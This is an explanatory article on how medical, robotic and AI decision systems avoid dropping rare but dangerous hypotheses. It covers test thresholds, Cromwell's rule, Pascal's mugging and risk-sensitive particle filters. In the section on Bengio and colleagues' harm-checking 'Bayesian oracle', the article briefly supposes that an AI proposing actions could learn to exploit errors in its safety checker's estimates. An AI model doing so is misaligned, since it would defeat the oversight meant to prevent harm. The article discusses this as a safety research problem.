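# How AI decision systems keep unlikely but dangerous possibilities under consideration

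## What it means to keep an unlikely danger under consideration

Diagnosis is reasoning from evidence back to its cause. Doctors diagnose illnesses from symptoms, engineers diagnose faults from a machine's readings, and an automated car's software identifies objects on the road from camera and radar signals. Computer programs now do part of this work in all three fields, and they commonly report whichever explanation the evidence makes most likely. This is a problem when the most likely explanation is harmless but a much less likely one would be fatal.

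When a patient comes to an emergency department with a burning pain in the chest, the likely cause is heartburn. A far rarer cause is aortic dissection, a tear in the inner lining of the main artery leaving the heart, which can starve the organs of blood. According to *Clinical recognition of acute aortic dissections*, a single-centre study, about one in 980 emergency patients with acute chest pain has such a tear, and by one estimate an untreated tear kills 1% of patients per hour. *Advances and Innovation in Acute Type a Aortic Dissection*, a review of treatment, gives a lower recent figure for the deadliest form, with 5.8% of patients dying within 48 hours of diagnosis, but this includes only patients whose doctors had found the tear. The tests for dissection are highly sensitive, and doctors miss it mainly because they do not suspect it. The symptoms do not always help. *Diagnosis of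 Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare* (Alter, Eskin and Allegra, 2015) reports that 20% of dissections come without chest pain and 6% without any pain.

Each possible explanation of the evidence is a *hypothesis*, and the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms is the *differential diagnosis*. In this case, dissection is a *dangerous alternative*, a hypothesis that is unlikely but would lead to serious harm if it were true and the doctor missed it. Doctors call these "must-not-miss" diagnoses. A doctor can keep one under consideration without believing it. The hypothesis has to stay on the list with a probability above zero, someone has to look for evidence for or against it, and the advice to the patient has to allow for it in the meantime.

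### How evidence changes a small probability

Suppose 1% of patients like this one have a tear, and a certain sign on examination appears in 80% of patients with a tear and 8% of those without. (These numbers are invented.) Of 10,000 such patients, 100 have a tear, and 80 of them show the sign. Of the 9,900 without a tear, 792 also show it. So 80 of the 872 patients with the sign, or about 9%, have a tear. The 1% is the *prior probability*, before the doctor takes the sign into account, and the 9% is the *posterior probability*, afterwards.

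The same calculation is shorter using odds. The prior odds of a tear are 1 to 99. The sign is ten times as common with a tear (80%) as without one (8%), so the odds become 10 to 99. Only that ratio affects the result. The sign's *sensitivity*, the share of cases with a tear in which it is present, is 80%, and its *specificity*, the share of cases without a tear in which it is absent, is 92%.

This sign makes the tear nine times as probable as before, but the patient still probably doesn't have one. A program that prints only its top answer would print "heartburn" both before and after the sign. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 50%, provided the two signs occur independently of each other both in patients with a tear and in patients without one. If the prior were the real frequency of one in 980, a single such sign would raise the probability to only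 about 1%. It takes several pieces of evidence to make a small probability look serious, so the program has to keep the hypothesis under consideration while it gathers them.

If the prior probability of a condition is zero, no evidence, however strong, can raise it, because any number times zero is zero. A prior can be zero without anyone entering that value. If a disease is missing from the list of conditions a program can name, its probability is in effect zero for every patient the program assesses.

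### Four ways to lose a dangerous alternative

A program can lose the torn aorta at four different points between the symptoms and the advice.

An AI system may never *generate* the dangerous hypothesis. For example, a patient types "burning chest pain after meals" into a chatbot that runs on a language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). The reply lists five causes but omits aortic dissection.

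A program may generate the hypothesis and then *prune* it, which means it stops tracking it, usually to save computation. For example, a symptom checker that keeps only the five most likely causes after each answer drops aortic dissection after the first question. When the patient says in answer to the sixth that the pain began suddenly and went through to the back, the program can't raise the probability of dissection because it no longer tracks that hypothesis.

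A diagnostic program may also keep aortic dissection on its list without seeking a test for it. The program ranks dissection eighth, at 1%, and keeps asking about meals and antacids because those questions best separate the two leading diagnoses. The 1% stays the same because the program never collects evidence about dissection.

Finally, the program may name the danger but give advice that ignores it. For example, it might list a tear in the aorta as a possibility, then recommend an antacid and an appointment next week. This is *under-triage*, rating a case as less urgent than it is. Sending every patient with heartburn to hospital by ambulance would be the opposite error, *over-triage*.

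The distinction matters in practice because fixing one failure does not fix the others. Adding diseases to a program's catalogue does not help if the program then prunes them, and a complete list does not help a patient whom the program sends home. An examiner who scores only the list will miss the last two failures.

Hospital records contain similar failures by people. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients in five Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). One patient had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. Doctors diagnosed a common skin infection, and when the patient's condition worsened overnight, they suspected a clot in the lungs. The cause was necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under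 the skin, and the reviewers listed failure to consider it among the faults. Another patient, who had pancreatic cancer, developed fever and abdominal pain. The team considered an infection of the abdominal fluid but set it aside because they judged the cancer a more likely cause. A fluid sample confirmed the infection the next day.

Doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 40 of the 52 patients with errors, and gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis in 26. Thirty-one patients got needed tests late or not at all. These groups overlap heavily. The reviewers found nearly seven contributing factors per error, so one patient's diagnosis can go wrong at several points. The judgements were also hard to make, and the two reviewers at first agreed on only 18 errors. They identified most of the others by discussing cases on which they had disagreed. They read each record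 in chronological order to limit hindsight bias, but this probably did not remove it.

### Premature closure

In research on human diagnosis, *premature closure* means committing to a conclusion before there is enough information to support it. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that Mark Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found faults of reasoning or knowledge in about three quarters of them. Premature closure was the most common of these faults. It was also among the three most common biases that physicians reported in their own errors in the survey *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*. Both findings are weak evidence of what the doctors were thinking, because someone inferred it after the outcome was known.

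Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students twelve written cases, including aortic dissection. Some cases contained a salient detail that pointed to the wrong disease. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for instance, the detail could lead students to diagnose a return of the patient's old prostate cancer. Average scores, where 1 is a fully correct diagnosis, were 0.27 on cases without such a detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the start. The early detail also made students read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49. If it had made them weigh two diagnoses, they should have slowed down.

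The experimenters are cautious about this result. They had told the students to work quickly and that a first impression is often correct, which encourages the behaviour they were measuring, and students who read fast may have been looking for confirmation of a first idea. Scores were low even without a distracting detail, and Al Essa and colleagues suspect that lack of knowledge makes people open to such bias.

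In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, medical education researcher Geoff Norman (2026) goes further, arguing that the misleading detail is real evidence. Even a system that updated its probabilities perfectly would, he says, move towards the wrong disease after reading it, and nobody would call that a bias. His argument explains the wrong answers well, but it does less to explain the faster reading, or why that appeared only when the detail came early. Norman also sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise their biases reduces their errors.

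His point matters for the design of programs even if he is wrong about the students. A program can update its probabilities correctly and still rank the wrong disease first, because the evidence so far favours that disease. The patient's safety then depends on how the program uses the probability it still assigns to other diagnoses.

### How much harm missed diagnoses do

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* that 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year after a missed or late diagnosis of a dangerous disease. For each of 15 diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases per year by the share of patients seriously harmed after a missed or late diagnosis. For stroke, 952,000 cases times 9.8% gives about 94,000. They then extrapolated to all diseases. Their plausible range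 is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting cases gives 549,000.

In a later editorial, *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker (2025) used newer visit data to raise the estimate to about 909,000. As a check, he assumed that diagnostic error accounts for 5% to 20% of all deaths, which gave a range of 308,000 to 1.42 million. The wider range is safer to rely on because the narrower estimates come from one research group and depend on error rates from many separate studies. Nobody knows how many of these harms better diagnosis would have prevented, and the totals leave out injuries from false alarms and needless tests.

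The rate of missed diagnoses varies widely between diseases. According to figures compiled by Newman-Toker and colleagues, doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 1.5% of heart attacks and 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and dissections. The aortic figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 21% to 52%, and other counts differ. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* traced 98 aortic emergencies in southern Sweden and found that staff had missed 16 at the first visit, but it counted only cases that came to light within 30 days. *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments* reports that autopsies in Berlin suggest about half of the aortic tears nearest the heart may remain undetected.

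Heart attacks are much more common than dissections, which must explain part of the gap. Newman-Toker credits the low rate of missed heart attacks to new tests, quality measures with financial incentives, and chest-pain protocols. Such a protocol requires doctors to consider a dangerous alternative whatever their first impression, but it covers only the dangers it names. In the Swedish cases, ECGs suggested a heart attack in 43% of the patients whose aortic emergency was missed, compared with 15% of the others, and an initial suspicion of heart attack was also associated with a missed diagnosis. There were only sixteen missed cases, but we would expect this pattern if doctors overlook a dangerous condition when the evidence for another diagnosis seems strong.

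### Why ranking by likelihood is not enough

Choosing the most likely hypothesis is a sound rule for many tasks. If the probabilities are right and every mistake is equally bad, no other rule leads to fewer mistakes on average. A program that transcribes speech or sorts holiday photos can safely follow it, because one wrong word or label is about as bad as another and the user can correct it.

Applied to chest pain, the rule produces a program that never names dissection. The program is right about dissection in 979 of 980 patients, an accuracy of 99.9%, but it is useless because it misses every case. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is zero. Accuracy doesn't reflect this failure because it counts a missed dissection and a needless scan as one mistake each. When the mistakes are weighted by the harm they do, a test can be worthwhile at a probability far below the one at which anyone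 would believe the diagnosis.

The opposite policy, scanning everybody with chest pain, is no better, because it would mean 979 scans of people without a tear for each person with one. Newman-Toker and colleagues warn against this trade-off, and don't consider diagnosis improved if doctors catch more true cases only by accepting more false alarms. That standard seems too strict for a program that ranks by likelihood alone. Such a ranking doesn't account for the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, so it may already strike the wrong balance between them.

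Several kinds of evidence bear on whether programs can do better. Decision theory shows when a small probability justifies a test, once someone has quantified the harms. In simulations and robot experiments, the experimenter knows the truth and can see at which step an algorithm drops a rare hypothesis. Statistical guarantees limit how often a list of possible answers omits the right one, under assumptions that may not hold in a real clinic. Written medical cases show what language models leave out and whether a remedy changes that, although no patient's treatment depends on the answer. Experiments with people test whether anyone acts on a program's warning, and records from systems in use count missed cases, false alarms and sometimes deaths. An accident investigation can trace a single failure from the sensor to the collision, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

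## Decision theory: when a small probability justifies a test

A doctor who puts the chance of a dangerous disease at 1% can leave it untreated, test for it, or treat it without a test. Decision theory compares these options by their *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used this comparison to derive the threshold probabilities of disease at which the best option changes.

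### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and C the harm of treating someone who doesn't. B and C are in the same unit and compare treatment with doing nothing, so doing nothing scores zero. If a doctor treats every patient like this one without a test, a share p of them gain B and the rest lose C. The average result is pB − (1 − p)C, which is above zero when

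p > C / (B + C).

Now add a test with sensitivity s, specificity c and harm T, where T covers the risk, discomfort and cost of the test itself. The doctor treats the patients who test positive and nobody else. A share ps of the patients are ill and test positive, and they gain B. A share (1 − p)(1 − c) are well but test positive anyway, and they lose C. Every patient bears T. The average result is psB − (1 − p)(1 − c)C − T, and collecting the terms in p shows that testing beats doing nothing when

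p > [(1 − c)C + T] / [sB + (1 − c)C].

This is the *test threshold*.

When the disease is more probable, the doctor may do better to skip the test. Treating at once reaches the ill patients whom the test would miss, a gain of p(1 − s)B, and avoids the harm T. It also harms the well patients whom the test would have cleared, a loss of (1 − p)cC. Treating at once beats testing when p(1 − s)B + T is greater than (1 − p)cC, which gives

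p > (cC − T) / [(1 − s)B + cC].

### A worked example

Suppose a drug often saves people with a certain infection and occasionally harms people without it. The invented values are B = 50, C = 1, s = 0.98, c = 0.95 and T = 0.1. Without a test, treating is better than doing nothing when the probability of infection is above 1/51, or about 2%. Testing is better than doing nothing above 0.15/49.05, or about 0.3%, and treating at once is better than testing above 0.85/1.95, or about 44%. The table gives the average result per patient, with doing nothing always counted as zero.

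| Probability of disease | Test, then treat positives | Treat without a test | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.95 | Do nothing |
| 0.33% | 0.01 | −0.83 | Test |
| 1% | 0.34 | −0.49 | Test |
| 3% | 1.32 | 0.53 | Test |
| 20% | 9.66 | 9.20 | Test |
| 60% | 29.28 | 29.60 | Treat |

The doctor should test for the infection even when its probability is only 1%. Of 1,000 such patients, 10 are ill, and the test finds 9.8 of them on average, a benefit of 490. Treating the roughly 50 well patients who also test positive subtracts about 50, and the testing subtracts another 100, which leaves a net gain of about 340. Treating all 1,000 without testing would save the 10 but harm the other 990, for a net loss of 490.

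At these low probabilities, the test threshold depends heavily on T, the harm of the test. The formula in Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* assumes that the test itself does no harm, which would lower the threshold here from 0.3% to 0.1%. If T were 0.5, the threshold would rise to 1.1%, and the doctor should no longer test at a probability of 1%. If T were above about 0.9, testing would not be the best option at any probability.

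Doctors and programs rarely know p exactly. If the true probability is 1%, a doctor will still choose to test after estimating it at 3% or at 0.33%, which is just high enough to justify testing. A threefold error in either direction leaves the decision unchanged for any true probability between about 0.9% and 14.5%. Outside that range, it can change the decision. A doctor who takes a true 0.5% for 0.17% will stop considering the disease, losing 0.10 per patient on average. One who takes a true 0.2% for 0.6% will order a test that does a net harm of 0.05.

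Errors of this size are realistic. In *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008) followed 8,138 emergency patients whom doctors were testing for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Before the results came back, the doctors estimated each patient's probability of having a clot. Among patients they placed between 15% and 40%, only 10.4% had one, so those estimates were about 1.4 to 4 times the actual rate. Among patients they placed above 40%, 31% had one. Overestimates like these lead to too much testing. The study could not detect the more dangerous error of badly underestimating a patient's risk, because a doctor who does so orders no test and the patient never enters the study.

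### Thresholds in emergency medicine

For pulmonary embolism, *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to put the test threshold at 1.8%. The test measures D-dimer in the blood, a substance the body releases when it breaks down clots. The test itself is almost harmless, but *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* explains that a positive result obliges the doctor to order a CT scan of the lungs, and at probabilities below 1.8% those scans do more harm than good.

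The 2004 study also produced a checklist of eight questions, such as whether the patient is over 49 or has a swollen leg, to identify patients below the threshold. When Kline and colleagues tried it, 1,666 patients had both a doctor's estimate under 15% and a "no" to every question. Sixteen of them (1.0%) had a clot or died within 45 days. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.6%, below the researchers' threshold, which they had rounded to 2%. For 80% of all the patients in the study, doctors ordered the test for a clot even though they thought another diagnosis was more likely.

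*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* again uses Pauker and Kassirer's method and reports a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Doctors want to miss fewer cases than that. According to *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, emergency physicians in one survey would accept missing fewer than 1% of major cardiac events. Dutch family doctors in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* aimed for a miss rate between 0.1% and 1.0%.

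An accepted miss rate differs from a test threshold because the miss rate is an average over everyone doctors send home, while the threshold applies to each patient. A group with an average risk of 1% can include some patients at 4%, who should have had the test. But the surveys and the calculations also seem to reflect different values. A doctor who misses a heart attack will regret it and may be sued, and the formula leaves out both unless someone adds them to B.

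Estimates for aortic dissection are much further apart. Taylor and Iyer (2013), in *A decision analysis to determine a testing threshold for computed tomographic angiography*, compared the expected health of patients with and without testing. They found that a D-dimer test is better than no test above a probability of 0.013%, a CT scan of the aorta is better than no test above 0.03%, and a scan is better than a D-dimer test above 0.6%. These thresholds are so low because early treatment saves many lives and a scan does little harm. The results depended strongly on the patient's age and the risks of cancer and kidney failure. *Evaluation of the Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Risk Prediction Tool* reports that surveyed emergency physicians thought it best not to investigate aortic emergencies below a probability of 1%, which is more than thirty times Taylor and Iyer's threshold for choosing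 a scan over no test.

Cost explains part of the gap. *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* (Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024) models a typical British hospital that sees about 3,300 patients a year whose symptoms could come from a torn aorta or a related emergency. About 8.5 of them (0.26%) have one of these conditions. Hospitals of this size now do about 300 scans a year for these conditions. A strict rule that scans only patients with at least two kinds of warning sign would need 275 scans a year and miss five cases. A broader rule, adapted from a Canadian guideline, also scans patients with one kind of warning sign and a raised D-dimer. It would need 1,085 scans and miss 0.6 cases a year, at an extra cost of about £26,000 for each additional year of life in good health. A still broader rule would need another 514 scans a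 year to find less than half an additional case, at an extra cost of £137,000 for each additional year of life in good health.

According to the paper, the Canadian rule is worth its cost at £30,000, the upper limit British health economists commonly use, but hospitals may not have enough scanners to follow it. On these figures, the test threshold depends on how much a health service can spend as well as on the disease. A program that uses a threshold calculated on medical grounds alone would order more scans than many hospitals could carry out.

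Every such threshold implies how many false alarms count as much as one missed case. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, which evaluates a program for heart patients, gives this number as (1 − p)/p for a threshold of p. The number is 49 at a threshold of 2%, 99 at 1%, and about 3,300 at 0.03%. A program that reports a disease only when it is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, so it gives the two errors equal weight.

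### The value of information

In this framework, a test is worth what it adds to the expected result of the best decision. In the worked example, when the probability of illness is 1%, the best choice without a test is to do nothing, which scores zero. A perfect, harmless test would let the doctor treat exactly the patients who are ill and would score 0.5. This gain is the *value of perfect information*. At this probability, even a perfectly accurate test would not be worth doing if its harm exceeded 0.5. The imperfect test in the example is worth 0.44 before subtracting its harm and 0.34 after.

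A test that can't change the decision has no value. In the example, if the probability of infection is 60% before the test, a negative result still leaves a 3% chance of infection. That is above the 2% threshold for treatment, so the doctor should give the drug whatever the result. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* reports a real case of this kind. When a clot was highly probable before testing, neither a negative scan alone nor a negative scan with a negative D-dimer test was enough to rule it out by the 1.8% threshold.

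The same principle applies to choosing which questions to ask. Questions about meals may distinguish well between the two leading causes of chest pain, but the answers matter little if the advice is the same for both. A patient asked whether the pain began suddenly would probably say "no", but a "yes" could be a reason to send them to hospital. A program that chooses questions by value of information will tend to ask this one, which a program designed only to reduce uncertainty will tend to skip.

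However, the program has to look more than one question ahead. A single sign as strong as the one in the earlier aortic example raises a probability of 0.1% only to about 1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 2%, one such sign would not change the decision, so a program that values each question separately won't ask about either of two such signs. But finding both would raise the probability to 9%, where treatment is clearly worthwhile.

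Researchers use the same idea to decide whether to commission a study. Thokala and colleagues estimated that removing all uncertainty about the numbers in their aortic model would be worth £4.46 per patient. For about 797,000 patients a year over five years, that comes to £17.75 million, which is the most it would make sense to spend on research to reduce that uncertainty.

### Zero priors and causes that are not on the list

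These calculations assume that p is above zero. A probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so no test would ever be worthwhile. Statisticians therefore advise against giving a probability of zero to anything that is logically possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this advice *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

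In the British study that supplied the patients for the aortic model, clinicians rated the likelihood of an aortic emergency from 0 to 10, and they gave most patients a 0. When Thokala and colleagues reran the model without those patients, the share with an aortic emergency rose from 0.26% to 0.61%, and the Canadian rule needed only 465 scans a year. But both calculations give the hospital the same eight or nine cases a year, so the second in effect treats every 0 as correct. Thokala and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether those ratings were all correct.

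Giving the true hypothesis a prior probability of zero not only rules it out but can also make a program nearly certain of a false one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that observes tosses of a fair coin. The program assigns equal probability to a bias towards heads and an equally strong bias towards tails, and zero probability to the coin being fair. Suppose the biased coins land on their favoured side 60% of the time. If heads lead by ten after 100 tosses, which is unremarkable for a fair coin, the program favours the heads-biased coin by 58 to 1. When tails later lead by ten, it favours the tails-biased coin by the same odds. Its probabilities never settle, however many tosses it observes, and it is often nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

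Cromwell's rule protects only hypotheses that someone has thought of. One remedy for the rest is to reserve some probability for "other causes". Suppose a program gives heartburn 70%, a strained muscle 28% and other causes 2%. The patient's blood pressure is then found to differ between the two arms, which happens in 1% of patients with either heartburn or a strain. If the program assumes that 20% of patients with other causes show this sign, the probability of other causes rises from 2% to 29%. Without the reserve, the sign would not change the probabilities of heartburn and a strain, so the program's output would not show that neither explains it.

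The 20% is hard to justify, because nobody can say how often a sign occurs in diseases that nobody has specified. If the figure were 2%, the probability of other causes would rise only to 4%. "Other causes" also has no specific treatment or test, so a program can't apply the threshold formulas to it as it would to a named disease. The reserve is mainly useful as an alarm. When it grows, the program should stop choosing among its listed causes and pass the case to someone who can widen the search.

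### Judging an action by the worst plausible hypothesis

The threshold formulas weigh each hypothesis by its probability. Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule for powerful AI systems, in which a separate program checks each action before the system takes it. They compare the situation to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who correctly predicts a disaster. Going by the most pessimistic member would never underestimate the danger, but it would be far too cautious if some members had absurd theories, so Bengio and colleagues consider only theories that are still plausible given the evidence.

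The proofs assume that the true theory is on the program's list with a prior above zero, and that the list is countable, meaning that one could number its entries. They also assume that the program can calculate each theory's posterior probability, that harm is a yes-or-no event, and that each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will lead to harm.

The first result covers observations that are independent draws from an unchanging source. For each action, the program finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent draws unrealistic.

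The second result drops that assumption. The program ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It then judges the action by the highest harm that any of the kept theories predicts. Let δ be the tolerated chance of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program always keeps the true theory and so never underestimates the harm. This holds because the true theory generates the evidence, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

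Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 90% chance of heartburn, a 9% chance of a strained muscle and a 1% chance of aortic dissection. Sending the patient home leads to serious harm in 0.1% of cases of heartburn or strain and in 50% of dissections. The average probability of harm is 0.6%, so a program that uses the average and forbids actions with more than a 5% risk would allow the patient to be sent home. A program that uses the highest risk among the kept hypotheses would forbid it if α is 0.5%, because dissection is still kept and the predicted risk is 50%. That prediction stays at 50% as evidence against dissection accumulates, then drops to 0.1% when the probability of dissection falls below 0.5%.

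The guarantee requires an α much smaller than that. If the prior is one dissection in 980 patients with chest pain and the accepted chance of failure is 5%, α has to be below about 0.005%. With the accuracy that Thokala and colleagues give for the D-dimer test, a negative result lowers the probability of dissection from 0.1% to about 0.0065%, which is still too high. The program would therefore not send home a patient with ordinary chest pain and a normal blood test. Under Taylor and Iyer's calculation, testing would already have stopped by this point.

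Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated gambling game with ten levers. One of 1,024 hidden patterns, which the program initially treats as equally likely, determines how much each lever pays on average. If a single payment exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers tend to be the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a program with α near zero forbade almost every lever, so few games ended in an explosion but the winnings were small. With α near one, it forbade little and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging the predicted harm over all the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Averaging with a strict limit on risk avoided explosions completely.

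So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst-case rule to averaging with a strict limit. The case for the worst-case rule rests on the proof, which doesn't cover dangers missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues name overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the posteriors and the chance that the system proposing the actions will learn to exploit errors in the estimates. The game also showed that checking actions one at a time lets risk accumulate. Even a program that knew the hidden pattern often lost when it allowed a 10% risk per turn, because taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion in about 93% of games.

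### Pascal's mugging

The test threshold falls as B rises. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, for any probability above zero there is some harm large enough to justify a test. In the worked example, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion would justify the test if B were about three million times larger. Cromwell's rule forbids setting the probability to zero, so a system that followed both that rule and the test threshold could spend all its effort on far-fetched catastrophes.

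Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it with a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold it with a promise instead of a threat. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

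One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that Bostrom's Pascal already thinks a repayment of 20,000 livres much less likely than one of 100, and the mugger does not object. This reply works in general only if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, and nothing guarantees that it does. The economist Robin Hanson suggested building such a penalty for large stakes into the prior, but, as Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes, Yudkowsky objected that it could rule out large dangers even when they are probable enough to take seriously. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect the future of humanity.

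Another reply is to limit how much any loss can count. If no loss can count for more than L, a precaution that itself causes a loss of K is never worthwhile against a danger with a probability below K/L. This is reasonable for decisions about a single patient, since the worst outcome is roughly that patient's death, and it explains why medical thresholds stay between about 0.01% and 2%. The limit causes a problem for larger decisions. If it is set at a million deaths, the system would assign no value to reducing a disaster that kills a billion people to one that kills a million.

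Precautions also do harm. In the model of Thokala and colleagues, each CT scan carries a 0.15% risk of causing cancer, about one in 670, so scanning for a disease with a probability of one in a million would cause far more illness than it found. That harm is reason enough not to test for most far-fetched diagnoses, but it does not answer the mugger, because a large enough promised reward outweighs any fixed harm. Handing over the wallet might also cause a vast disaster, perhaps by angering a rival magician. We would then have to compare two minute probabilities with no data on either, and any slight reason to think one larger would decide the matter. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Russell then asks how far this would protect Pascal from future muggers.

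The simplest reply is a plausibility floor, a probability below which a system takes no action on a hypothesis. The α in Bengio's rule works as such a floor, and the rule also limits the stakes because it counts harm only as happening or not happening. A system with a floor ignores real dangers just below it. A risk of one in two million falls below a floor of one in a million, yet across 100 million patients it amounts to 50 cases. The result also depends on how finely the system divides the hypotheses, because two forms of a disease can each fall below the floor when the disease as a whole would not. For decisions about individual patients, these drawbacks seem acceptable if the floor is well below the test threshold and the system applies it to groups of related diseases. The system should apply the floor only to its actions and keep the hypothesis in memory so that later evidence can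 raise its probability.

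## Simulation and robot experiments: how programs lose rare hypotheses and how they can keep them

Keeping a hypothesis in memory takes computation, and a machine can be in far more states than any computer can list. Kurien and Nayak (2000), in *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking*, describe spacecraft models with 150 or more components, each with about four states, such as open, closed or stuck. That allows about 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. An onboard program can track only a few of them and assigns the rest a probability of zero. This shortcut saves computation, but it can make the program lose a fault even when the model gives that fault a reasonable prior probability.

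### The particle filter

Robots often track their own position and condition with a *particle filter*, an algorithm that represents its beliefs about a changing system by a limited number of sampled guesses, called *particles*. One particle might stand for a rover at a certain spot, moving at a certain speed, with its third wheel jammed. The share of particles in a state serves as the estimate of that state's probability. Dearden, Willeke and colleagues (2004), in *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers*, describe the three steps that the filter repeats for every new sensor reading:

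1. *Predict.* For each particle, the filter draws a possible next state from a model of the machine. A particle with healthy wheels usually keeps them, but occasionally one jams.
2. *Weight.* The filter gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of the actual reading if that guess were true.
3. *Resample.* The filter draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights. Guesses that predicted the reading well get several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear.

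Suppose a wheel has a 0.001 chance of jamming at each step, and a filter has 1,000 particles, all with working wheels. In the first step, one particle's wheel happens to jam. The next reading shows the rover veering to one side, which is 200 times as probable if the wheel is jammed. The jammed particle now has a weight of 200, against 999 for the others combined, so it holds about 17% of the total weight and resampling produces about 167 copies of it. A second such reading raises the share to about 98%. An exact calculation would give the same percentages.

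However, the number of particles that jam in the first step is random. The chance that none of the 1,000 jams is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The filter's estimate is then zero when it should be 17%, and weighting and resampling can't correct it because neither creates particles in the fault state. A rover's computer has time for very few particles. With 100, about 90% of steps put no particle in the fault state.

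If the wheel stays jammed, the filter can sample the fault at any later step, so it may detect the fault late instead of missing it altogether. With 100 particles, the first particle representing a jammed wheel appears after about ten steps on average. If the same 0.001 probability is split equally among ten different faults, the average wait for a particle with the right fault is about 100 steps.

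A fault particle can also vanish soon after the filter draws it, even when no evidence counts against the fault. If the next reading is equally probable with and without the fault, a single fault particle among 1,000 has the same weight as every other particle, and resampling has a 37% chance of leaving it out. After five such readings, the chance that all its copies are gone is about 73%.

In most uses of particle filters, losing a very unlikely state hardly matters because it has little effect on the average. But in fault detection, the rare states are the ones engineers are looking for. Dearden and colleagues point out that an action appropriate for a fault-free rover may be catastrophic for one with an undetected fault.

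### Sampling in proportion to risk

*Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001) proposes giving more particles to states that would be dangerous to overlook. Its example is the Space Shuttle, whose engines are so reliable that a failure remains improbable even when some evidence points to one. Instead of allocating particles in proportion to the posterior probability p(x | data) of each state x, as an ordinary filter does, the risk-sensitive filter allocates them in proportion to r(x) × p(x | data), where r(x) is a number called the state's *risk*.

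Suppose a jammed wheel has a posterior probability of 1% and a risk of 100, and normal driving has a probability of 99% and a risk of 1. Probability times risk is 1 for the jam and 0.99 for normal driving, so about half the particles represent a jammed wheel. The filter still estimates a 1% chance of a jam, because each particle's contribution is divided by its risk.

The algorithm needs two changes to produce this distribution. It draws the first set of particles from risk times prior probability, and it replaces the weight in step 2 with

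w = [r(xₜ) / r(xₜ₋₁)] × p(zₜ | xₜ),

where xₜ is the particle's new state, xₜ₋₁ its previous state and zₜ the new reading. The last factor is the ordinary weight. A particle that has just moved from normal driving to a jam has its weight multiplied by 100, and one that returns to normal has its weight divided by 100. A particle that stays jammed gets no further multiplication.

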